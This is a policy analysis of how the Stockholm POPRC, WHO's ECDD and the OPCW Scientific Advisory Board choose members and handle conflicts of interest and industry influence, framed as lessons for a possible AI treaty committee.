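# Membership, conflicts of interest and industry influence in treaty scientific committees, and what they imply for an AI committee

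## The three committees and what their advice can set in motion

Some international treaties ban or restrict certain toxic chemicals, drugs or weapons agents by naming each one in an annex or schedule. Because new substances keep appearing, these treaties include a procedure for adding to the list, and a committee of scientists usually advises on what to add. Such a listing committee's advice can help end the sale of a product in most of the world, so manufacturers and governments care a good deal about who sits on the committee, what its members own and whom they work for. Rules on membership and conflicts of interest are meant to keep commercial and political interests from deciding the committee's scientific conclusions. A treaty that controlled particular AI systems or methods would probably need a similar committee, and companies employ many of the experts in that field.

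Three existing committees have faced the problem under quite different treaties.

| Committee | Treaty | Who receives its advice | Who changes the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC) | Stockholm Convention, 2001 | The Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all governments in the treaty | The Conference of the Parties |
| WHO Expert Committee on Drug Dependence (ECDD) | UN drug conventions of 1961 and 1971 | The World Health Organization's Director-General, who passes recommendations to the UN | The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states |
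| Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW Board) | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | The OPCW's Director-General | The member states |

### A fixed text and a growing list

The Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), an unofficial copy of the treaty, sets out one procedure for changing the treaty's text and a much easier one for changing its lists. In both cases the Parties (states, or bodies such as the European Union, that have consented to the treaty) try for consensus and can fall back on a three-quarters vote. A change to the text binds only the Parties that ratify it, and only once three-quarters of all Parties have done so. A new listing takes effect for every Party one year after the UN Secretary-General circulates it, except for those that object in writing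 within that year.

A Party can reverse that default for itself by declaring, when it joins, that a new listing will bind it only if it ratifies that listing. This can delay a listing by more than ten years. The Conference listed the insecticide endosulfan in 2011, and the listing came into force for Canada on 1 August 2022, according to a treaty notice from the Government of Canada (2022).

The scientific tests that a chemical must meet are harder to change than the lists. The tests are in separate annexes, which the Parties can amend only by consensus, so a single government can block a change to them, although it cannot block a listing on its own.

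### Chlorpyrifos and the POPRC

The European Union proposed listing chlorpyrifos, a broad-spectrum insecticide, in 2021, and it was listed about four years later. The treaty secretariat checks only that a proposal contains the required information. The POPRC, a committee of 31 experts, then reviews the proposal in three stages, each named after an annex.

At the screening stage (Annex D), the Committee asks whether a chemical persists in the environment, accumulates in living tissue, travels long distances and causes harm. Chlorpyrifos passed in January 2022. The Committee then writes a risk profile (Annex E) and uses it to decide whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to cause harm serious enough to call for global action. The chlorpyrifos proposal stalled at this stage when some members doubted the severity of the effects in September 2022, and the Committee did not adopt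 the profile until October 2023. The last stage, the risk management evaluation (Annex F), covers possible control measures and their social and economic costs. In September 2024 the Committee recommended listing chlorpyrifos. These dates come from *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, part of a reporting service on environmental diplomacy.

The Conference of the Parties then listed chlorpyrifos for elimination in May 2025, with many time-limited exemptions, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) records. Some of the exemptions went beyond what the POPRC had recommended. When the Committee next met, its chair, Peter Dawson, said that adding exemptions was the Parties' prerogative, while a South African observer complained that the Conference seemed to have undone the Committee's work.

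Legally, the Conference must only take "due account" of the Committee's recommendations and decide in a precautionary manner. Its decisions use even milder wording. In the listing of the industrial chemical PFHxS, which appears in the UK Government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024), the Conference is "taking note" of the Committee's recommendation. In practice, however, the Conference had by October 2025 listed all 22 pollutants that the Committee had ever recommended.

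That record probably overstates the Committee's authority. Governments designate the POPRC's members, so a state that dislikes a proposal can expect its objections to come up in the Committee, long before the Conference votes. The proposals that reach the Conference have already withstood those objections. Governments can also soften a listing through exemptions, so they have less need to refuse it outright.

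A scientific committee's influence depends heavily on the voting rule of the body above it. The Rotterdam Convention, which requires exporters of certain hazardous chemicals to get the importing country's informed consent, also has a scientific review committee, but its Parties can add chemicals only by consensus. They have agreed that the herbicide paraquat and chrysotile asbestos meet every criterion for listing, yet for years they have failed to list either. When the Stockholm and Rotterdam Parties held joint meetings in 2025, the Stockholm Parties listed chlorpyrifos for elimination, but the Rotterdam Parties could not agree to list it, even though their list carries a lighter obligation.

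### How a few members can hold up a proposal

POPRC members must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt a recommendation "as a last resort" by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Endosulfan, for example, went through all three stages by majority vote.

They are reluctant to use it, however. In autumn 2025 the Committee considered a risk profile for brominated dioxins and furans, toxic by-products of processes such as waste burning. Many members wanted to move ahead, and fifteen spoke for a compromise under which the Committee would adopt the profile and keep collecting data. Members from India, China and the Maldives found the evidence unconvincing. The Chinese member, Xuezhi Xiao, opposed any vote and argued that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted the chemicals to advance. Nosiku Munyinda of Zambia replied that a lack of scientific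 certainty should not stop a proposal, which is the rule in Article 8 of the treaty. Dawson did not call a vote, and the Committee deferred the matter for a year. IPEN, a network of campaign groups against toxic pollution, said the deferral would delay global controls until after the 2027 Conference. A revised profile was on the agenda for September 2026, according to the preview in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*.

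If the Committee sets a proposal aside at screening or after the risk profile, a Party can ask for reconsideration. If the Committee sets it aside again, the Party can take the dispute to the Conference, which may order the review to continue. On a plain reading, though, these remedies apply only to proposals the Committee has "set aside", not to those it has deferred. Article 8 does not limit how often the Committee may defer, so a few doubtful members may be nearly as useful as a majority to anyone who wants to keep a chemical on the market, at least for a while.

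### Two drug conventions, two kinds of weight

The route for drugs is shorter. A critical review by the ECDD can begin with a formal notification from a government, a recommendation from the Committee's working group or an earlier pre-review. The Committee normally carries out pre-reviews for substances that doctors use as medicines. WHO staff assemble the file, which runs from chemistry and toxicology to medical use and illicit manufacture. WHO's *Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* (2025) lists the main criteria: the potential for dependence and abuse, the harm to public health and the therapeutic value. The experts can recommend that the UN place a substance under control, move it to a stricter or looser schedule, or remove it from control, or that WHO only keep it under surveillance. WHO's Director-General sends the recommendations to the UN, where the Commission on Narcotic Drugs decides.

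Cannabis has been the most closely watched recent case. The ECDD reviewed it in 2018, and WHO sent its recommendations to the UN in January 2019. On 2 December 2020 the Commission voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from Schedule IV of the 1961 Convention, which lists drugs the treaty treats as especially dangerous. Cannabis remained under international control in Schedule I, and the Commission adopted none of WHO's other cannabis proposals.

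The weight of WHO's view depends on which convention applies. Under Article 3 of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the Commission may add a drug to a schedule "in accordance with" WHO's recommendation. In effect, it can only accept or decline the recommendation, not substitute a measure of its own. It decides by a simple majority of those voting.

Under Article 2 of the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", so the Commission may not revisit WHO's pharmacological findings. But the Commission also weighs economic, social, legal and administrative factors, and on those grounds it can choose a different schedule or decline to act. Its scheduling decisions need the votes of two-thirds of all its members, and the cannabis vote would have fallen well short of that. WHO's scientific findings thus have more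 formal protection under the 1971 treaty than under the 1961 one, but its choice of control measure has less.

Scheduling decisions under both conventions bind states without ratification. Decisions under the 1961 Convention take effect for each Party when it receives notice. Those under the 1971 Convention take effect after 180 days, and Parties have a limited right to apply fewer controls. A Party that objects to a decision under either convention can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review it.

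### Advice to one official

The OPCW Board has a much less direct role in listing chemicals. Under its terms of reference, in the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004), it advises the Director-General, who can then give specialised advice to the member states. The Board comments on changes to the schedules of chemicals only "as necessary", and only on changes that states have already proposed. It does not screen proposals and cannot stop them.

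The best-known recent change concerned the Novichok nerve agents, which came to public attention after the poisonings in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made one proposal and Russia another, and in November 2019 the member states added chemicals from both to Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled category. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, such a proposal goes to the 41-state Executive Council. If the Council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days, the change is approved; otherwise all the member states decide together. The Article does not require the states to wait for the Board's opinion.

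A company that wanted to keep a chemical off these schedules would do better to lobby a foreign ministry than a Board member. The reverse is nearly true of the POPRC, because a proposal can reach the Conference only through the Committee, and no recommendation has yet failed at the Conference. The ECDD falls between the two, because its medical findings are hard to overturn but its recommendations can still lose a political vote. In general, interested parties can be expected to put more effort into a committee when its advice is more likely to change the outcome and when more money or security is at stake. Advice can also matter without affecting what is listed. The OPCW Board assesses methods that inspectors use or might use, so its advice can affect how closely they look at a chemical plant.

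### Conflicts of interest and two kinds of independence

All of these reviews require judgment. The POPRC must apply its screening criteria "in a flexible and transparent way", and the main question in the dispute over brominated dioxins was how much evidence is enough. Experts can honestly disagree about that, and an outsider has trouble telling whether a member's doubt is sincere or serves an interest. Committees therefore consider a member's circumstances, which they can check, as well as the member's reasoning.

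A conflict of interest is a financial or other interest that could unduly influence an expert's judgement on the matter under review. It may take three forms, which are easiest to see with an imaginary toxicologist on a committee that is reviewing a pesticide:

- The conflict is *real* if the toxicologist owns shares in the manufacturer while the review is going on.
- It is *potential* if the shares are in a company whose products are not under review but could come up next year.
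- It is *apparent* if the interest may not sway the toxicologist at all but could lead others to question the result, as when a former student now runs the manufacturer's laboratory.

None of the three amounts to misconduct, and a member with a real conflict may still be right about the toxicology. Apparent conflicts matter because governments have to accept advice they cannot easily check. The OPCW Board's terms of reference require members to disclose any activity that may affect their "impartiality or appearance of impartiality".

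In a treaty committee, independence from governments is separate from independence from companies, the kind most people think of, and an expert can easily have one without the other. A chemist at an environment ministry may have no ties to industry but depend for a career on a government that opposes a listing, while a company scientist may have no obligations to any ministry. The three committees differ in their members' formal relationship to governments. ECDD members serve as individual experts and represent no country. OPCW Board members also serve as individuals, though states nominate them, while governments designate the experts on the POPRC.

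The founders of the OPCW Board in particular worried about its independence from governments. France first suggested a scientific council in 1987, during the treaty negotiations, and later argued that science could provide an objective assessment above national interests. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* describes how negotiators kept the wording vague so that delegations could read it in different ways. The vagueness got the Board into the treaty but left open how to divide responsibility between the Director-General and the states. The commission that prepared the new organisation between 1993 and 1997 never agreed on the Board's terms of reference. The member states settled them only in December 1997, when the Board's independence from governments and from the OPCW's own decision-making bodies was under active debate.

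Pressure from industry and pressure from governments often coincide. The trade publication AgriBusiness Global reports that India's association of pesticide manufacturers led the opposition to the chlorpyrifos listing with the Indian government's support, citing the cost of alternatives and the circumstances of farmers in developing countries. The outcome included a five-year exemption for uses in agriculture, animal health and termite control. A disclosure form covering only shares and consulting fees would miss an industry position that a government had also adopted.

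## How members are chosen and whom they work for

The Indian government supported the country's pesticide manufacturers in opposing the chlorpyrifos listing, and an expert it had chosen sat on the POPRC in autumn 2025. It could not have chosen a member of the ECDD, and it could only have nominated candidates for the OPCW Board.

| | POPRC | ECDD | OPCW Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 31 | Decided for each meeting | 25 |
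| Who proposes members | Governments | WHO, from its panels of experts | Governments |
| Who appoints them | The Conference of the Parties | WHO's Director-General | The OPCW's Director-General |
| Length of service | Four years, at most two terms in a row | One meeting; a place on a panel lasts up to four years and is renewable | Three years, at most two terms in a row |
| Required expertise | Assessment or management of chemicals | Drug dependence, including toxicology, pharmacology and psychiatry | Scientific fields relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention |

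### Seats for countries on the POPRC

The Stockholm Convention's *POPRC Members* page sets out fixed regional shares of seats: eight for African states, eight for Asian and Pacific states, three for Central and Eastern European states, five for Latin American and Caribbean states, and seven for "Western European and other" states, a UN grouping that includes Canada and New Zealand. Governments designate experts, and the Conference of the Parties confirms their appointments, taking into account geography, gender and the mix of expertise. The 31 members whom the Earth Negotiations Bulletin named in October 2025 match the regional shares exactly.

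The treaty has 186 Parties, so only about one in six can have an expert on the Committee at any time. Governments therefore have to agree on which countries get seats before experts are chosen. The Conference did this at its first meeting, in 2005, when it listed the governments that would each nominate one member. The Stockholm Convention's *Members of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* includes part of that list. Among the African states, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia and Mauritius received two-year seats, while Burkina Faso, Morocco, Sierra Leone and South Africa received four-year ones, so that the first members would not all leave together. The limit of two consecutive terms applies to the expert, not the country. Chad and Mauritius both had members whose terms began in May 2008, and Sierra Leone had one again in 2025.

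Turnover is still heavy. In 2025 the Conference appointed 15 experts, nearly half the Committee, for terms from 5 May 2026 to 4 May 2030, according to a Stockholm Convention list of meeting documents. Eleven of the members at the autumn 2025 meeting, before those terms began, were also new. The chlorpyrifos review took the Committee more than two and a half years, so the experts who screen a chemical may not be the ones who make the final recommendation.

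The easiest way to keep a scientist off the POPRC is for the scientist's own government to designate somebody else. The Conference could presumably decline to confirm a name, but its criteria concern the balance of the whole Committee more than the merits or interests of one person. Neither the Committee nor the treaty secretariat has a stated role in the choice. Parties also designate the outside experts on the roster from which the Committee can invite help. Governments that are not Parties cannot designate members or roster experts. The United States has signed the Stockholm Convention but not ratified it, so American officials attend as observers, who may speak but not vote.

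The requirement for expertise in "assessment or management" is broad enough to include toxicologists who have never run a regulatory programme and officials who have never published a toxicity study. This makes some sense because the last stage of a review deals with control measures and their costs, which a pesticide registrar may understand better than a professor.

Regional shares also matter if the Committee votes. With all 31 members voting, a two-thirds majority takes 21 votes, so 11 members can defeat a recommendation. The African, Asian and Pacific, and Latin American and Caribbean members together hold 21 seats, which leaves the other ten members one vote short of blocking a recommendation. No region can carry or stop a vote alone, and members do not simply follow their region. When the Committee discussed brominated dioxins in 2025, Kazuhide Kimbara of Japan agreed that the proposal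 could advance, but the members from India, China and the Maldives, which are in the same regional group as Japan, objected.

The Convention's page on membership does not mention pay or travel costs. A ministry official who serves as a member presumably does Committee work while on the ministry's payroll.

### A new ECDD for each meeting

The ECDD has no permanent members. Under WHO's *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees*, the Director-General selects a small group from a large pool of experts when a meeting is due. A small committee works better and costs less, but it cannot include every relevant discipline and every region's experience, so WHO keeps a larger pool to draw on.

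To build the pool, the Director-General sets up an advisory panel for a field and appoints people to it. Anyone with relevant qualifications or experience is eligible. WHO must consult the national authorities concerned before it makes an appointment, and it must tell all member states whom it has appointed. Under the Regulations, the Director-General should also encourage nominations from developing countries. A government can object to a candidate when consulted, but the wording of the Regulations does not give it a veto. In practice, WHO may be reluctant to override an objection because it needs governments' cooperation.

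For each meeting, the Director-General decides how many experts to invite and, "as a general rule", selects them from one or more panels. The selection should balance regions, genders, disciplines, and developed and developing countries. It should also include "different trends of thought", which the published rules for the other two committees do not require. In drug policy this could matter as much as geography, because a psychiatrist who treats addiction and a physician who prescribes opioids for pain may interpret the same evidence differently.

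The Director-General can keep someone off the committee by not inviting them. Ending a panel appointment early requires a report to WHO's Executive Board, whose members are designated by governments, but the Regulations require no explanation for leaving a panel member out of a meeting. Panel members who are not on the committee can still ask to attend as observers at their own expense, and WHO may invite them to comment in writing.

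An expert who is invited once may not be invited again. WHO usually convenes the ECDD each October, so the membership can change every year. This lets WHO match the experts to the substances on the agenda. But if a member annoys WHO, or annoys a government that WHO wants to please, WHO could also leave them out the following year without having to dismiss them.

Members receive no fee. WHO reimburses their travel and pays a daily living allowance during meetings, so they have one less reason to accept a company's or ministry's money for the trip. But a member's usual employer still pays for their working time, unless the member takes leave or has retired. Unpaid service probably favours people whose institutions treat committee work as part of the job.

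Once appointed, members may not seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside authority. This is a stronger statement of independence than only saying that members serve in a personal capacity, but it does not address the more ordinary pressure on members who know what their employers would like to hear.

### Two filters at the OPCW

An expert needs both a government's nomination and the Director-General's approval to join the OPCW Board. Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), each state in the treaty may nominate one or more experts. The Director-General consults the states and then appoints 25 of the nominees. The appointments must cover the necessary scientific fields and be distributed fairly among regions, but the Board has no fixed regional quotas like the POPRC's. The OPCW document index lists calls for nominations in 2011,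 2015, 2017, 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022, so states have often been able to propose new people.

Governments can keep a scientist off the committee by not nominating them, and the Director-General can do so by choosing another nominee. Members must be citizens of states that are party to the treaty, but on a plain reading the nominating state need not be the scientist's own. A chemist whose own government does not nominate them could therefore ask another. The Director-General can choose only from the nominees, so the leading specialist in a field cannot have a seat unless a state nominates them.

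The terms of reference are unusually direct about where members may work, naming research institutions, universities, chemical companies, and defence and military organisations. Candidates should show evidence of scientific standing, such as publications and international experience, with preference for people who know how the treaty operates. The membership should balance research, development and applications. WHO's Regulations and the Stockholm Convention's membership page don't name companies as a source of members, but they don't rule out company employees. In both cases, particular interests are handled under the declaration rules.

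The OPCW is probably this open because defence laboratories do much of the work on nerve agents and on protection against them, and chemical companies know how large plants run. Norman Govan, a specialist at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a British government laboratory, joined the Board on 1 January 2020. Govan had been senior scientific adviser for the decontamination of Salisbury and Amesbury after the Novichok attack in 2018 (Dstl, 2020). Few people can have had comparable practical experience, but Govan gained it while working for a government with a direct interest in how the world responded to Novichok. The OPCW could hardly have had the experience without that connection. Govan was appointed in a personal capacity and so did not speak for Britain, but this did not require Govan to leave Dstl.

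Scientists can also advise the OPCW without a government's nomination by joining a temporary working group, which studies one problem for a limited time. A Board member chairs each group, and the Director-General can fill the other places with specialists the Board lacks, choosing from states' lists or from suggestions by the Board and its members. Recent groups have covered biological toxins, chemical forensics and artificial intelligence. The Board reviews each group's report and can comment on it, but must attach the report unaltered to its own annual report.

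The OPCW is less clear than WHO about who pays for members to attend meetings. Its secretariat provides administrative and technical support, but the terms of reference do not specify who pays for members' travel. The rules require members to disclose every year who funded their attendance at ad hoc meetings and working groups. As worded, this requirement does not cover the Board's ordinary yearly session, perhaps because the OPCW pays for that itself. The OPCW has also repeatedly asked for voluntary contributions to a trust fund for the Board, most recently in January 2022, according to its index. The disclosure rule and these requests suggest that the regular budget does not cover everything and that an employer or a government may pay for some trips.

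A Board member is harder to dismiss than an ECDD member. The Director-General can dismiss a Board member during a three-year term only for "just cause", such as leaking confidential information or seriously violating the Board's code of conduct, and must give the whole Board written reasons.

### Where the members work

Formal rules set out who is eligible to sit on a committee. Counting members by employer would show who actually sits on it, but the published lists of names allow only a very incomplete count.

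For the POPRC, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's list of October 2025 gives 31 names and countries but no employers. One member, Lamin Jaiteh of The Gambia, is a confirmed regulator, serving as registrar of pesticides and hazardous chemicals at the country's National Environment Agency (Jaiteh, 2026, *The role of the new Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution*). The other 30 are unclassified and may include people from universities, defence laboratories, companies or anywhere else. The list also predates the new terms that began in May 2026. The secretariat publishes members' CVs separately, so a fuller count is possible in principle.

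The designation rule leaves governments free to choose academics as well as their own officials, as earlier records show. The UN Environment Programme's *List of Participants* (2006) includes Anahit Aleksandryan, who headed the hazardous substances and waste division of Armenia's environment ministry, and Ian Rae of Australia, an honorary professorial fellow at the University of Melbourne. Aleksandryan was still a member a year later, according to the *List of Participants* (2007). These two examples don't show the proportions of officials and academics today.

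WHO's public description of the ECDD, dated March 2025, gives the members' fields but not their names or employers, so readers cannot use it to classify any member. Even a complete list would cover only one meeting. WHO says the members have no conflicts of interest, but that claim depends on the declarations members file and on how WHO judges those declarations.

At the OPCW, the most recent document in the index titled "Composition of the Scientific Advisory Board" dates from February 2004, which is too old to show who sits on the Board now. Govan is a confirmed defence-laboratory employee but may have left the Board, since two full terms from January 2020 would have ended in December 2025. All 25 current seats therefore remain unclassified by employer.

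The membership lists do not establish that ministries dominate the POPRC, universities the ECDD or defence laboratories the OPCW Board, though the appointment rules make each a reasonable guess. An employer's name would also not fully show whom a member depends on, since a university chemist may rely on a company's research grant and a retired official may not depend on anyone.

### What designation by governments gains and risks

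The POPRC's conclusions affect governments, and designating its members gives them some ownership of the work. A country with little money for laboratories can still have an expert present when the Committee decides whether evidence collected mainly elsewhere is good enough. In the debate on brominated dioxins, Bertin Dossa Bossou of Benin pointed to the lack of data from Africa. Members from smaller countries also lead some of the work, as Jaiteh did in chairing the working group that prepared the draft.

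Members also explain the science to their governments. After the 2025 Conference added exemptions that the Committee had not recommended, Jaiteh urged fellow members to brief their countries' delegates on the evidence behind the Committee's advice. Most of the experts had attended the first week of that Conference, according to Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member. Experts whom no government had chosen might find it harder to be heard there. Members' ties to their governments may partly explain why the Conference has listed every chemical the Committee has recommended.

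Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member, observed that several countries examined their own uses of the chemicals only after the Committee had finished its review, and then asked the Conference for exemptions. If government-designated experts are supposed to bring national information to the Committee early, the arrangement did little for these countries.

The main risk is that a member's scientific role becomes hard to separate from their job. Jaiteh is also The Gambia's alternate contact for UN negotiations on a new science panel for chemicals and waste, according to UNEP's *SPP OEWG National Focal Points*. This isn't improper, and a small environment agency may have only a few people who could do either job, but it means one official gives scientific judgements in one forum and represents a government in another. The Cameroonian member, Joswa Aoudou, came closer to mixing the two when he welcomed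 the Conference's additional exemptions and complained that the Committee had passed over some of them despite "political, administrative, and scientific evidence". The Committee is not meant to weigh political evidence in a risk profile, although it does take social and economic considerations into account at the later stage. A member who wants a second term also needs the government's support again, which can influence the member even without instructions.

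### What selection by one official gains and risks

WHO can deal with many conflicts of interest before a meeting starts by choosing whom to invite. If a pharmacologist on one of its panels advises the manufacturer of a painkiller that the ECDD is about to review, WHO can invite another pharmacologist instead. The committee still has the expertise it needs, and nobody has been accused of wrongdoing. The POPRC cannot easily do the same, because governments designate its members and the Conference confirms them. Asking a member to stand aside therefore also affects a country's seat.

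WHO's Director-General has a great deal of discretion over the ECDD. The Director-General sets the committee's size, picks its members and prepares the draft agenda, and a meeting is not normally valid unless the Director-General's representative is present. The Director-General can also draw the chair's attention to any statement in a report that might harm the interests of WHO or of a member state. The chair may then delete the statement without consulting the other members, though changing its wording requires their written approval. A government that disliked a passage could therefore seek its removal without going through the whole committee. The rule alone is not evidence that any government has done this for a drug review.

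The WHO Director-General cannot rewrite a committee's report without its consent, and any disagreement with the chair about a passage goes to the Executive Board. Governments choose the Director-General, which makes the office accountable to them but also gives them a reason to expect its attention. A company or government trying to influence the choice of experts has to persuade only one office at WHO, whereas at the POPRC it would have to work through many governments.

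The OPCW's Director-General appoints Board members from candidates nominated by states, so neither a government nor the Director-General can fill a seat alone. But a candidate has to be acceptable to both, which may work against scientists who have criticised their own governments or the organisation. Because its subject is chemical weapons, the Board has good reasons to meet in closed session and have its members sign secrecy agreements, but this would also make it hard for outsiders to notice a problem.

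How much damage a badly chosen member can do depends on how the committee reaches its conclusions. WHO's rules forbid votes on scientific questions, and an ECDD member who disagrees can have a separate opinion included in the report. The OPCW Board seeks consensus and records minority views when it can't reach one. On either body, a lone dissenter can weaken the advice but cannot formally stop it from reaching the Director-General. At the POPRC, a few members can delay a proposal for a year, as they did with brominated dioxins. A single seat is therefore probably most valuable to an interested government or company on the POPRC, where the government that fills the seat has almost complete control over who is chosen.

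## What members declare, who judges it and what follows

In all three systems, experts first report their own interests, and whom they report to depends on who chooses them. A POPRC candidate gives a declaration of interests to the government that wants to designate them, which passes it to the treaty secretariat. An ECDD candidate sends a form to WHO. An OPCW Board member informs the Director-General.

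The POPRC's rules are in decision SC-1/8, the Stockholm Convention's *Rules of procedure for preventing and dealing with conflicts of interest*. The Conference of the Parties adopted it in 2005 and changed parts of the procedure in 2009 and 2011. WHO has a standard form for all its outside experts and separate guidelines for the staff who read it. The OPCW has a few short rules.

### What experts have to report

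POPRC candidates must declare their own commercial interests, those of a partner, and those of the "administrative unit" that employs them, such as a university department. Patents and shares count only if they are current. Jobs, consultancies, paid research and other support count if they fall within the past four years. Unpaid positions count, as do grants paid entirely to the department. Candidates must also declare talks about a future job with an interested company, and ties to a competitor, because a company that sells a substitute may gain from a ban.

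For each interest, the expert names the company and describes the tie but does not have to give its value. An official reading the form therefore cannot tell a $500 shareholding from a $500,000 one without asking.

A broader question covers any professional relationship in the past four years with a company that makes or sells chemicals or pesticides, or with a body that represents such companies. The relationship need not concern the chemical under review. Experts must also declare anything else that could affect their objectivity or how others see it. SC-1/8 defines a potential conflict as any interest that a reasonable person could be unsure whether to report, so being unsure is a reason to declare it. These questions come from the 2005 form, and the Conference adopted a revised form in 2009.

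WHO asks for more, and the September 2014 version of its form covers the interests of the expert, a spouse or partner, and children. Experts report employment, consulting and research support from the past four years, including support for their research unit, and state its value. If they leave out an amount, WHO assumes the interest is significant. They must also declare current investments worth more than $5,000 overall, non-monetary support, such as equipment or paid travel, worth more than $1,000, and whether anyone other than WHO is helping to pay for their trip to the meeting.

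WHO asks experts about pay from companies and from any "other organization" with an interest in the subject, which can be a government body or a non-profit group. Experts also report testimony they gave for a company or organisation in the past three years, and any office in which they defended a position on the subject. A psychiatrist who had recently led a campaign for looser drug laws would have to report it even if no company was involved.

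Panel members fill in the form when they join a panel and again before each meeting, because an interest that is harmless in general may be serious for a particular drug. Temporary advisers, who join the discussion but not the decision, must also fill it in. Observers and industry spokespeople do not, because WHO considers their affiliations obvious.

The OPCW Board's rules contain no comparable questionnaire. Under Rule 7 of the 1998 rules of procedure, members must immediately disclose any activity "in which he or she is involved" that could affect their impartiality or its appearance. The rule does not list interests, set a minimum value or a look-back period, or mention partners or employers. A duty this general can cover ties that a form might omit, but members have to decide for themselves whether, say, owning inherited shares is an "activity".

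Under Rule 7, members must also notify the Director-General if they know of a colleague's activity that could affect that colleague's impartiality. SC-1/8 and WHO's code of conduct contain no such duty. This duty could be useful in a small field such as nerve-agent chemistry, where specialists tend to know who works with whom, although many people would be reluctant to report a colleague.

Each system also has a code of conduct. Under Rule 8, OPCW Board members must arrange their private affairs so as to preserve public confidence, act in good faith and give nobody preferential treatment. SC-1/8 has very similar wording and adds more specific prohibitions. POPRC members may not act as paid go-betweens, profit from inside information or take improper advantage of their position after they leave. They may not accept gifts or hospitality from anyone likely to have dealings with the Committee,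 but the next item in the list allows "customary hospitality", so it is unclear whether a member may accept a dinner invitation from a trade association. WHO's code puts more weight on discretion, and experts may not comment publicly on a committee's work without WHO's consent.

### Who assesses the declaration

Under SC-1/8, governments have "primary responsibility" for compliance and are to check for conflicts before they designate anyone. The secretariat can query a candidate's suitability, but only through the government. If doubts remain, it may refer the case to the Bureau, a small group of officers the Conference elects from among the governments. The Bureau can only make a recommendation to the government concerned. If that government disagrees, it can ask the Conference to consider the matter.

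Neither the secretariat nor the Bureau can reject a candidate before appointment. Only the Conference can, and governments there would have to turn down another government's choice, probably over an interest whose size nobody had reported. Members who acquire a new interest after their appointment must also report it through the government that designated them. At that stage, though, the secretariat can raise a suspected conflict with the member directly.

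At WHO, the official in charge of the meeting is usually the first to read the form, and compares it with the expert's CV. An interest is insignificant if it has little to do with the subject, is trivial in size, or has expired and is unlikely to affect the expert now. If the official judges an interest insignificant, they must record that conclusion in writing before WHO may send the invitation.

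If an interest could be significant, the official discusses it with the head of the unit and technical staff. They consider its value, how closely it relates to the subject, whether it is less than four years old, and whether it belongs to the expert or an institution. If it belongs to an institution, they also consider the expert's role there, because a department head whose laboratory depends on one company's grants has more at stake than a lecturer in the same department.

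Staff then apply what WHO calls a "balancing test", weighing how far the interest could be expected to influence the expert against how well the available safeguards would protect the committee's decision. They also consider what the expert would contribute and whether anyone else could contribute it. The same consulting contract might rule out a pharmacologist when twenty others know the drug, but not when only two do. Staff should also consider whether a well-informed member of the public might reasonably think that the interest had tainted the work. If so, WHO should limit or end the expert's involvement instead of merely disclosing the interest.

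WHO's compliance and ethics office gets involved mainly when the technical unit is unsure. In most cases, the unit that needs an expert's help also judges the expert's interests, and it may be tempted to find them minor. Several precautions partly offset this. The unit should start with a large pool of candidates so that it can still fill the committee if some are ruled out, and it should search the internet for interests that candidates didn't declare. Most members should have no disclosed interest that could create a real or perceived conflict, and the chair should have no such conflict at all. Under what appears to be an earlier version of WHO's guidelines, chairs were generally to have no declared interests of any kind.

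The OPCW's Director-General decides alone and without written criteria how to handle a Board member's disclosure, but must first share it with the other members. This makes an awkward disclosure harder to ignore, because 24 other specialists know about it and can judge how serious it is.

### What can happen to the expert

WHO can respond to a significant interest in several ways. If the interest is fairly minor, WHO can let the expert take part fully, with the interest disclosed to the other participants and in the report. It can also exclude the expert from the relevant part of the meeting, from the decision, or both. It allows this partial exclusion only when the other members need to hear the research or views of the best-qualified people. Staff can also exclude the expert completely, after consulting a senior official.

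Experts who refuse to fill in the form cannot take part. Those who cannot reveal the details of an interest, perhaps because of a confidentiality agreement, must at least say that a conflict may exist, and WHO may then exclude them. WHO may also decline to reappoint experts who left out relevant information.

The OPCW's Director-General has fewer options. Under Rule 7, the Director-General can ask a member either to give up the activity or to stop taking part in the Board's work altogether. The rule does not provide for recusal from a single discussion, although a member could presumably volunteer to sit one out. A chemist who consults for a company that makes detection equipment might therefore have to choose between the contract and the Board, even if the equipment comes up at only one session.

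Rule 10 allows dismissal for a gross breach of the code of conduct in Rule 8. The duty to disclose outside activities is in Rule 7, so failing to disclose one is not automatically grounds for dismissal. But Rule 10's examples are only illustrative, and the Director-General could argue that hiding a serious interest also violates the Rule 8 duty to preserve public trust.

The POPRC's original procedure was the slowest. If a conflict arose during a member's term, the Bureau could recommend temporarily suspending them from some or all of the Committee's activities, but only the Conference could impose the suspension, at its next session. The Committee meets every year and the Conference usually every two years. If the secretariat had discovered a conflict in the month after a Conference, the member could have attended two Committee meetings before the Conference could suspend them, and a chemical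 can pass screening in one meeting.

### The 2008 debate over closed sessions

The Committee took up this problem in Geneva in October 2008. Its chair, Reiner Arndt of Germany, said that no conflicts had arisen but that the Committee should have a procedure ready. He proposed a closed session before each meeting. A member with a conflict could then either stay out of both the discussion and the vote on the item, or join the discussion and abstain from the vote. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *4th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC-4)* (2008) reports that the members from Sweden, Switzerland, Japan and Ecuador supported the proposal. The Japanese member preferred to let the conflicted expert speak. An American observer wanted the sessions to be open, with written reports on their outcome.

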